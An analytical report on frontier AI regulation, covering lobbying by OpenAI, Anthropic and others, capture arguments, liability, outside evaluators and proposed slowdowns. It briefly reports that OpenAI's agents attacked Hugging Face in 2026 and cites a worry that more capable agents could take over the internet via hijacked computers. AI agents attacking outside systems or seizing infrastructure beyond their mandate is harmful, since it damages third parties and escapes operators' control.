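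These results are good evidence that a law sincerely intended to serve the public can help the largest companies, even companies it was partly meant to restrain. But they are weak evidence about the effects of SB 53 or RAISE, because the GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, with only a few concessions for size, while the two American laws apply to perhaps a dozen AI developers.

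The cause of the concentration also differs. Websites dropped small suppliers partly because each extra supplier added legal risk, and well-known ones seemed safer. AI laws could have a similar effect if customers demanded proof of compliance from every developer, even exempt ones. A hospital choosing between two AI systems might prefer the one whose developer has a published safety framework and an outside audit. No threshold in the law would prevent this, though a small developer could choose to publish the same documents.

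The EU's upper tier for general-purpose models is more like the GDPR because it has no revenue exemption. But it covers only models that cost millions of dollars to train, and most European AI start-ups don't train such models.

### Duties that open-weight developers can't meet

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't shut down the copies, see who is using them for what, or repair a fault in a copy that someone else is running. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by training it a little further. Such a developer could meet a duty to test the model before publication and to publish the results, but not a duty to monitor its use or recall it.

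SB 1047 dealt with part of this problem by limiting the shutdown duty to copies that the developer still controlled. But the developer would still have had to take reasonable care that others could not use the model, or versions of it, to cause catastrophic harm, so a cautious lawyer might have advised against publishing a powerful model at all. SB 53 has no such duty. The EU exempts many open-weight developers from its documentation requirements, but not for models in the upper tier.

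The FRONTIER Act revived the same argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who favours strong safety rules, describes the dispute in *AI #179 Part 2*. An early critic accepted that the bill would not kill open-source AI, but called it awful because a regulator could later move the thresholds. Mowshowitz answers that no law can both let anyone publish any model and prevent catastrophes. He is right, but a regulator's delegated power can also grow, as the critic fears. A legislature could meet both concerns by fixing the duties in the statute and letting the regulator adjust only narrow technical definitions.

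Amodei denies wanting to ban open-weight models. His *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), published in July after reports that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese ones, calls models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he does want mandatory safety testing. Testing is different from a ban for most models, but it has the same result for a model that fails. A closed model with equally dangerous abilities might still pass because its developer can filter what users ask.

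Start-ups that build on open-weight models seldom have to comply with frontier laws themselves. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible as its developer only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, and few start-ups come close. But they could still lose access to the next open-weight model. They could then switch to Chinese models, which many American companies already rely on and which Hot Air says can be 30 times cheaper. If officials banned those as well, the start-ups would have to rent from closed developers such as Anthropic. A testing rule combined with a ban on foreign models would therefore help incumbents far more than either measure alone.

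### A "DMV for AI"

In August 2026 David Sacks, by then the White House's former AI czar, turned his criticism to the idea of requiring approval before AI models are released. On the All-In podcast he attacked a proposed "FINRA for AI", which he said Amodei and Demis Hassabis were behind. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under the oversight of a federal agency, and people call it self-regulatory because the industry runs it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World Woke Up* (2026) quotes Sacks calling the "self-regulatory" label "a total fig leaf" for a new agency that would test and approve models and report to the government.

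He compared this agency to the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans queue for driving licences, and expected AI models to queue in the same way while China moved ahead. He also said that federal agencies take years to approve aircraft and medicines, and that AI approval would "become pure regulatory capture".

Amodei's framework of June 2026 called for qualified outsiders to test AI models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for an agency with the power to block or withdraw models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook for the AI age* notes that he based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance.

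The best reply to Sacks is that many regulated industries stay competitive. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he accepts that big chains probably find compliance easier. He also doubts that regulation is the main reason the car industry is concentrated. But the restaurant example favours his case, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. Two companies make most of the world's large airliners. The cost of designing an aircraft would keep most newcomers out even without certification, but certification adds years during which a newcomer has nothing to sell.

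Under a licensing system, developers have to wait for permission to release a model, so a shortage of inspectors would create a queue that delays everyone. Under a blocking system, they can release it unless the authorities act in time, so a shortage need not hold them up. Anthropic's draft bill is closer to blocking. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to stop a model with dangerous capabilities and too few safeguards. He said an independent evaluator's assessment would back the request. Sacks's comparison to the DMV is fair for licensing, but it describes this draft poorly.

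Even without licensing, developers could face a queue if they must pass tests before release and few organisations can run them. The amuse on X commentary gives the hypothetical example of a country with only three qualified bridge inspectors and a nine-month wait for an appointment. The shortage then works like a ban. Under the FRONTIER Act, congressional auditors would review the assessor market's capacity, independence and barriers to entry every year. These reviews would reveal any shortage of assessors but would not increase the supply.

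### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI development, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It gives "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" with five principles. These would apply to companies whose AI is at or near the most advanced level, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

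The first principle would require a company to assess the risks of a new frontier model when it starts training the model and when staff start using it, not only before release, and to disclose serious incidents. The second is compulsory testing by government agencies or third parties they license. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei says that such decisions need a "well-defined administrative process" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The third principle is to embed evaluators inside companies, with access similar to an employee's.

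The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models. After developing a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of later models. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

This wait of two or three months would probably slow the leaders more than anyone else. A September 2026 Townhall column puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, and competitors could close much of such a gap if they can keep working while the leader waits. The rule would be harder to apply to open-weight models. A developer could publish a record-breaking model on the first day and obey the rule itself, while everyone else used the model for AI research. Lawmakers would have to tolerate this or make the developer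 delay publication.

The limit could also help one incumbent against another. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) collects critics' suggestions that Amodei wanted the government to stop a rival that was pulling ahead. Anthropic says it delayed to improve security and alignment, and the timing is consistent with both explanations. The limit would not keep small companies out in either case.

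Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, while Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone it by only two or three days. These are median forecasts with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. If they are roughly right, the waiting period would slow frontier companies much more than the delay Anthropic has announced. That is weak evidence against the idea that Amodei asks only for rules that don't burden his company.

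The fifth principle is the most likely to keep new companies out. An agency would set capability levels and the safeguards required at each, then block the training or release of models that lacked them. A leading company that had already built those safeguards could continue, while a newcomer would have to build them before its model was allowed, possibly before it had any revenue. This would be easier if the leading company published its methods or sold the newcomer the tools.

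Amodei prefers blocking, but Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. His reasons concern safety, but such a cap would also suit entrants better, because it would bind the heaviest users first. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, argues in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that nobody can enforce the thresholds until reliable measures of capability exist. Amodei concedes that these are still in development. Desai also suspects that AI companies want barriers "which they will define", and whoever designs the measures will indeed have great influence over who passes.

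According to Freedom Bunker's summary, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the start-up Argil, says that rules aimed only at companies with armies of lawyers would let those companies write the rules and "close the club behind them". Argil presumably wouldn't need to join that group, since it makes AI video tools and is far from the frontier. The objection applies to a new company trying to become the next Anthropic, which would have to comply with the rules just as it was running out of money.

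Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. However, Anthropic's leaked draft of September 2026 had stronger pre-emption and weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act, according to thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino then promised to revise the pre-emption language. A single national rule may be better for competition, because learning fifty sets of rules is mostly a fixed cost, which weighs more on small companies.

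### Audits or liability

Some accelerationists would rely on lawsuits instead of regulators. The Townhall column published under the name of the conservative commentator Erick Erickson argues that audits suit Anthropic but liability doesn't, because an audit costs about the same for any company, while liability grows with what a product does. The column also complains that Amodei didn't mention product liability in his September essay. Erickson says Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column, which doesn't affect the argument.

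In a 13 September post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending they needed "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". He thought the risk of being sued over a serious cyberattack already gave them a commercial reason to slow down.

Amodei answered in November that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with regulations should not protect them from claims. He wants both regulation and liability, as the text of his essay in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* shows, so the charge that he wants approval in place of liability doesn't fit his stated position. That charge would fit a bill that gave audited companies immunity, and it is worth checking any final text for such a clause.

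Audit costs also rise with the number of models a company has, and liability brings fixed costs such as lawyers and insurance, so the contrast between fixed audits and growing liability is too simple. A single large claim can put a small company out of business even if it wins the case. A start-up with $50 million that causes $1 billion of damage can pay at most 5% of it, so victims bear the rest. This limit makes liability cheaper for the start-up than for Google, but it also gives the start-up less reason to be careful.

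The cost of liability to the incumbents depends on the legal standard. Under Amodei's version, a company that took reasonable care would pay nothing. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wants courts to use the doctrine for activities such as blasting with explosives, under which whoever carries out the activity generally pays for the harm even if they were careful. His version would cost frontier companies more, so someone who wants liability to discipline Anthropic should prefer it. It could also ruin a small open-weight developer, depending on how courts treated harm done by people who had downloaded its model.

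Neither version can compensate for the worst outcomes. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that a catastrophe can't be paid for afterwards, so it proposes combining licensing, independent evaluation, liability and financial backstops. Of the proposals discussed here, that combination would probably be the hardest on newcomers, because a company would need a licence to operate and enough capital or insurance to cover damage it might cause.

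### Which designs keep entrants out

Disclosure laws with a revenue threshold, such as SB 53 and RAISE, are the least likely to protect incumbents. Licensing before release is the most likely to protect them, followed by capability rules that demand expensive safeguards. The EU's upper tier and SB 1047 would burden a well-funded entrant with few sales, though probably not enough to stop a company that can spend $100 million on training. The FRONTIER Act protects entrants well on paper, but in practice that depends on having enough assessors when a company grows into its top tier.

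A law that uses only a computation threshold will gradually cover smaller developers, because more companies will train models above 10²⁶ operations as computing gets cheaper. A revenue threshold doesn't have this problem. California requires a yearly review of its definitions, so each year the legislature can consider raising the threshold and companies can lobby over it.

The size of any effect on competition is still unknown. California's law had been in force for eleven months when Amodei published his principles, and New York's had not yet taken effect. Regulators could learn a good deal by recording how many staff each developer assigns to compliance, how long tests delay a release, and whether developers stop publishing weights as their models near a threshold. Without a comparison group, even those records would not settle the question, because the cost of chips and researchers already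 keeps most companies away from the frontier.

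## Which rules have the largest AI companies lobbied for and against?

Most of the largest AI companies have lobbied to weaken or block binding safety rules, which is the opposite of what the capture claim predicts. Anthropic has supported more of these rules than its rivals, but in 2024 it asked for changes that weakened the strictest of them. OpenAI opposed California's safety bills in 2024 and 2025, then began asking for mandatory national rules in 2026. Both companies have said the rules should exempt small developers.

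### Who supported what

A dash in the table marks a gap in the evidence. The company may still have taken a position, since companies also lobby through trade groups. The table leaves out Nvidia because its best-documented lobbying concerns chip exports.

| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Andreessen Horowitz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Sought changes, later signed the code of practice | Signed the code | Sought changes, later signed the code | Refused to sign the code | Sought changes, later signed the code | — |
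| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Sought changes, then leaned towards support | Opposed | Opposed | — | Opposed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Opposed, then accepted | Supported | — | Opposed, then welcomed | — | Criticised |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Supported the final version | Criticised an early version, supported the final one | — | — | — | Opposed |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Supported | Cited as a transparency law | — | — | — | — |
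| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Supported | Supported | — | — | — | — |

The code of practice is a voluntary document that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's Act.

Trade groups make it harder to tell what individual companies lobbied for. Microsoft belongs to the software association BSA, which objected in August 2026 that SB 813 could move California away from international standards. BSA has many members, so its objection doesn't establish what Microsoft wanted.

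Companies also tend to become more supportive once a bill has passed, so support from before a vote is much better evidence of what they wanted. GovTech named Meta and OpenAI among the largest and most vocal opponents of SB 53. After Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, a Meta spokesperson called the law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. OpenAI now says it "has supported" SB 53, but CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* listed the company as an opponent while the bill was awaiting Newsom's decision.

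### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, at the first of six hearings on AI oversight. Leach (2026) studied all six in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. She argues that their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation seem infeasible or even anti-American. But people in the industry don't all want the same rules. Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified at the last hearing, which was for insiders' perspectives.

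Eight days after his testimony, Altman told reporters in London that the EU's draft AI Act would over-regulate, and that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply. He withdrew the threat within days.

That June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had also lobbied against parts of the Act in private, citing documents that the European Commission had released under freedom of information rules. European legislators had been considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with heavy obligations. In a seven-page paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Google and Microsoft had already argued that the main burden should fall on whoever applies a general system to a risky task.

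The paper also opposed an amendment that would have treated a system as high risk if people could mistake its text or pictures for human work. OpenAI thought a separate duty to label such content was enough. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 contained neither provision and gave makers of large general models a shorter list of duties.

OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but the documents don't show that its paper was the reason, because larger companies were making the same case. OpenAI told Time that European policymakers had asked for its comments and that the Act had changed a lot since then.

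The dates weaken the charge of hypocrisy somewhat. OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman's testimony, so its view of regulation could have changed by then. But Altman's remarks in London suggest that it hadn't changed much. He readily proposed licences for very capable future systems but was much less willing to accept duties on the products OpenAI was already selling.

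OpenAI's opposition to the high-risk label is poor evidence for the usual capture claim, that large AI companies want heavy rules to keep competitors out. A company with that aim would have welcomed the label, which would also have applied to any new developer of general models. OpenAI's position did mean costs for small companies, however. If the duties fall on whoever uses a model to screen job applicants, OpenAI's customers pay for compliance, and many of them are start-ups.

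In its response to the 2021 draft of the AI Act, Google asked EU legislators to make clear that open-source software was "out of scope" (quoted in Yew and Judge, 2025, *Anti-Regulatory AI*). The final Act exempts much open-source software. Google also told the EU that privacy-protecting techniques would make it hard to give regulators direct access to datasets.

### SB 1047

SB 1047 is a better test because safety advocates helped write it, its rules would have been binding, and the companies had to take sides before anyone knew whether it would become law. One of its three sponsors was the political arm of Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety.

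Google and Meta wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, in June 2024 to object. Meta argued that the bill would discourage developers from publishing open-weight models. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer told Wiener that the bill would burden start-ups.

Anthropic took a middle position. In a letter to Wiener on 23 July, it offered to support the bill if he changed it substantially. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly after a catastrophe, when a court would consider the quality of a company's safety plan in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. The existing version would have let the attorney general sue over inadequate precautions before anyone came to harm. Anthropic also wanted to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and a requirement that cloud providers check the identity of large customers. It asked for one stricter rule, which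 would require developers to publish their safety plans.

Anthropic also wanted to remove a section of the bill that would have required companies selling computing power or access to large models to publish uniform prices. Its reason was that the section had nothing to do with catastrophes. That is true, but the section was also one of the few that might have protected small customers from large suppliers.

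In August Wiener accepted several of the changes, removing the new agency from the bill and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was now much better and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic was not certain of this. In another comment on the bill, quoted by Yew and Judge, Amodei called the newness of the science of testing AI "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

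OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter dated the same day. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should set such rules. Eight days later the US government announced voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, contrasts companies' welcome of voluntary testing with much of the industry's effort to fight the bill.

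Elon Musk came out in favour of the bill in late August, when his company xAI was about a year old. Most of the established companies opposed it. Musk could easily afford to comply and isn't a typical founder, but the capture claim predicts roughly the reverse, with established companies supporting the rule and newcomers opposing it.

The episode also doesn't fit the idea that believers in effective altruism run Anthropic. Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the movement, asked for weaker enforcement of a bill that Hendrycks's group had sponsored, and even then did not clearly endorse it.

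### SB 53 and David Sacks's accusation

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mostly required disclosure. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. They dropped mandatory independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue level at which a developer counts as large. The higher threshold protected smaller companies, while dropping the audits mainly helped the large ones that would have had to pay for them.

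OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, proposed in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), that California treat a frontier developer as compliant with the state's requirements if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the code and already worked with the federal testing centre, so the proposal would have required almost nothing new of it. Lehane also asked California to exempt small developers from rules that larger companies could more easily follow.

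Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly after legislators narrowed it. KQED called this a big win for Wiener. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said it preferred federal rules, but it didn't want California to wait for them.

A month later, responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Sacks accused the company of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Pietsch quotes him as also calling Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

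Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had backed SB 53 only because Congress was slow. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help the whole industry, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine. He also thought openness now might prevent the kind of restrictive reaction that had held back nuclear power.

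The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state AI bills is hard to defend. OpenAI (2025) put the number of AI bills in state legislatures that year at about 1,000, and Anthropic had publicly backed very few of them. Anthropic had also helped weaken the most ambitious state AI bill in 2024. In June 2025, Clark criticised an early version of New York's RAISE Act, partly because he thought its fines could hurt smaller companies.

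There is a little more evidence for the charge of regulatory capture. Ticong's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that Anthropic argued the law would stop rivals from abandoning safety commitments to gain an edge. Anthropic already published the kind of documents that the law requires, so the law cost it little and prevented competitors from saving money by publishing less. But a company that sincerely feared competition would erode safety would want the same law. The law's revenue threshold excludes the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending, so the competitors it affects are OpenAI, Google and Meta.

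Anthropic's record on federal law is less reassuring, since its leaked draft bill was weaker on enforcement than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic seems to support rules more readily when they resemble what it already does. This is quite different from the strategy Sacks described, but it isn't selfless either.

### Chip exports

Anthropic wants the US government to keep advanced AI chips out of China, while Nvidia, which designs most of them, wants to sell them there. In April 2025 Anthropic urged the government to strengthen a Biden-era rule on chip exports and described smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia answered that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales". The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May.

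In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Amodei said at Davos the following month that this was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Both companies' positions suit their businesses. Nvidia loses sales under export controls. Chinese developers publish cheap open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's, and would struggle to improve them without good chips. But Anthropic has also accepted costs over China. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies under Chinese majority ownership. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Amodei also kept criticising Nvidia's chip sales after Nvidia agreed that November to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

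That is decent evidence that he means what he says about China, but weak evidence for the influence claim, because many people in Washington with no connection to effective altruism want the same controls for military reasons. The controls limit competition from foreign developers but leave American start-ups free to buy chips at home, although start-ups that build on Chinese models might have to use worse models.

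### Did OpenAI change its mind?

In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework that would build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. On 15 July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane called this approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard, which Congress then adopts. He wanted the standard to include independent audits and incident reports. He also warned against "mission creep", meaning states taking on national security decisions or technical reviews that federal experts could do better.

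OpenAI was therefore asking for compulsory audits before 20 July, when by its account it realised that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain that part of the change.

OpenAI's own cybersecurity incidents probably explain why, on 21 August, it asked California to toughen SB 53, the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

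Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could become a "moat" around established companies if they eventually applied to smaller ones, but that the protections might still be necessary. His company could gain customers from a monitoring rule, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its drawbacks. OpenAI had already paid for much of the work, so the rule would cost its rivals more. But under SB 53's revenue threshold, the rivals affected would again be other very large companies.

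On 9 September, Lehane went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He called for mandatory national regulation based on what models can do, with common tests, independent assessments and incident reporting, and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described this as a reversal. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* pointed out that the proposal was close to the system the EU had just agreed to scale back.

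Lehane endorsed four California bills on the same day and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to back some of them. According to NDTV, OpenAI had lobbied against some. Two of the four, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with outside assessors and auditors of AI. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that the endorsement came only hours before Newsom signed them. Anthropic had endorsed both in August. The California State Senate describes SB 813's framework as voluntary, and the bill was about to become law anyway, so OpenAI gave up very little by supporting it.

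OpenAI has consistently preferred a single federal standard. It gave that reason for opposing SB 1047 in 2024 and repeated it in 2025, and in September 2026 Lehane still wrote that he would rather have Congress than California require technical assessments. But OpenAI has changed its position on how much the standard should require and whether states should act in the meantime. In July Lehane didn't want states involved in technical reviews, and by September he was backing a state system for approving the people who do them.

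These are real changes in position, but OpenAI has yet to sacrifice much for them. Lehane wrote that the company expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he did not commit it to any of the bills in Congress. A fight over a specific federal bill would show more clearly what OpenAI supports, particularly if it had to choose between strong enforcement and overriding state laws. OpenAI also had other reasons to look responsible that month. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

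The threshold for coverage is the detail that matters most for competition. Lehane wants the rules to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and to leave start-ups alone. But a test based on capability alone could cover a well-funded start-up with few sales, while SB 53's revenue test mostly exempts such companies.

### Safety work as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge argue that companies can use safety work to avoid regulation, which is nearly the reverse of the accelerationists' argument. They distinguish between technology that helps a company avoid an existing law and technology that helps it change future laws. They borrow this distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 about how file-sharing software got around copyright law.

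Their examples of avoidance concern data. A company that trains a model on synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records, can argue that privacy law doesn't apply because the data describes no real person. This may protect people's privacy while also freeing the company from asking for their consent.

Yew and Judge's argument about future laws applies more directly to frontier companies. These companies present their tests of dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but describe the science of testing as not yet ready for binding rules. More research makes the voluntary system look more credible, while lawmakers keep waiting for the science to mature. Besides Amodei's comment on SB 1047, Yew and Judge cite a 2023 submission in which OpenAI called risk evaluations "nascent" and wanted government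 to concentrate on developing them.

They don't claim that the safety techniques fail, or that companies adopt them in bad faith. Their evidence is mostly company statements, so it shows how safety work could delay regulation, but not that it changed any legislator's mind. The science of testing really was young in 2023, and someone with no stake might have given the same advice.

Yew and Judge's argument fits the companies' conduct up to 2025 better than it fits 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for mandatory testing. It also applies to open-source releases, the accelerationists' favourite cause, which Yew and Judge count among the techniques that companies use to win exemptions. Their example is the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, which asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047.

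Companies can also influence regulators through the evidence they supply. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested for one form of this influence, information capture, in which well-resourced companies gain an advantage by overwhelming an agency with technical material. They collected public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies. After removing short comments, mass mailings and supplementary attachments, they had 2,664 left. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against about 100 comments they had marked up by hand.

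Businesses cited sources less often than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

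The researchers had also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Only 38 commenters, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses, made 55% of the self-citations.

These results count against the idea that companies swamp regulators with research in public comments. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because the business category covers 709 comments from every kind of company with an interest in AI. Removing the attachments may also have excluded some of the technical material that companies submitted. The study doesn't measure what officials did with the comments. Tran and colleagues cite research by Alexander Love on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies can also try to change rules through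 private meetings and other routes that leave no public citations to count.

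## Would outside evaluators and a joint slowdown serve the companies or check them?

Outside evaluators are a real check on an AI company only if the company can't choose them, control their income or stop them from publishing. Anthropic's arrangement with the nonprofit METR meets more of these conditions than its arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. A joint slowdown is harder to defend from the accelerationists' criticism. It might reduce a danger that no company can reduce alone, but competitors who agree to hold back products may break American antitrust law, and the Trump administration is suspicious of requests for an exemption.

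### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

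He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it making AI systems behave as intended. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so, but he doesn't want training to halt.

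Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this step and asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

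In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support. In the third step, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for these agreements, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

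Amodei wrote that coordination would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This makes the plan more realistic, since few companies will volunteer to lose their market. But a cartel offers its members the same advantage, since they all produce less and none falls behind the others.

### Who has agreed to what

Sam Altman backed the call to slow down and promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk also agreed with Amodei but made no commitments. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Satya Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control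 oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia saw no need for coordination. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes him telling companies "don't release it" if they aren't confident a product is safe.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

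Anthropic has done the most on the first step. It announced a partnership with Accenture on 18 September and gave six METR researchers employee-like access in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is also evaluating Anthropic's work, and that Anthropic is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

The other steps have moved more slowly. Chris Lehane said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks, but nobody has announced a joint limit on the pace of development. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The American and Chinese governments did agree to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which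 Amodei praised in November, but it doesn't limit the pace of development.

### Why companies might need to slow down together

The safety case for coordination rests on a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI companies rate each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
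| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if they slowed down together. They can reach that outcome only if each can trust or check the other.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies this reasoning to frontier companies and argues that if one paused alone, another would take the lead and development would continue. He cites a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and others that described the problem in similar terms. Anthropic was founded two years later, so nobody invented the argument to protect Anthropic's lead. But Askell worked at OpenAI at the time, and OpenAI had its own lead to protect.

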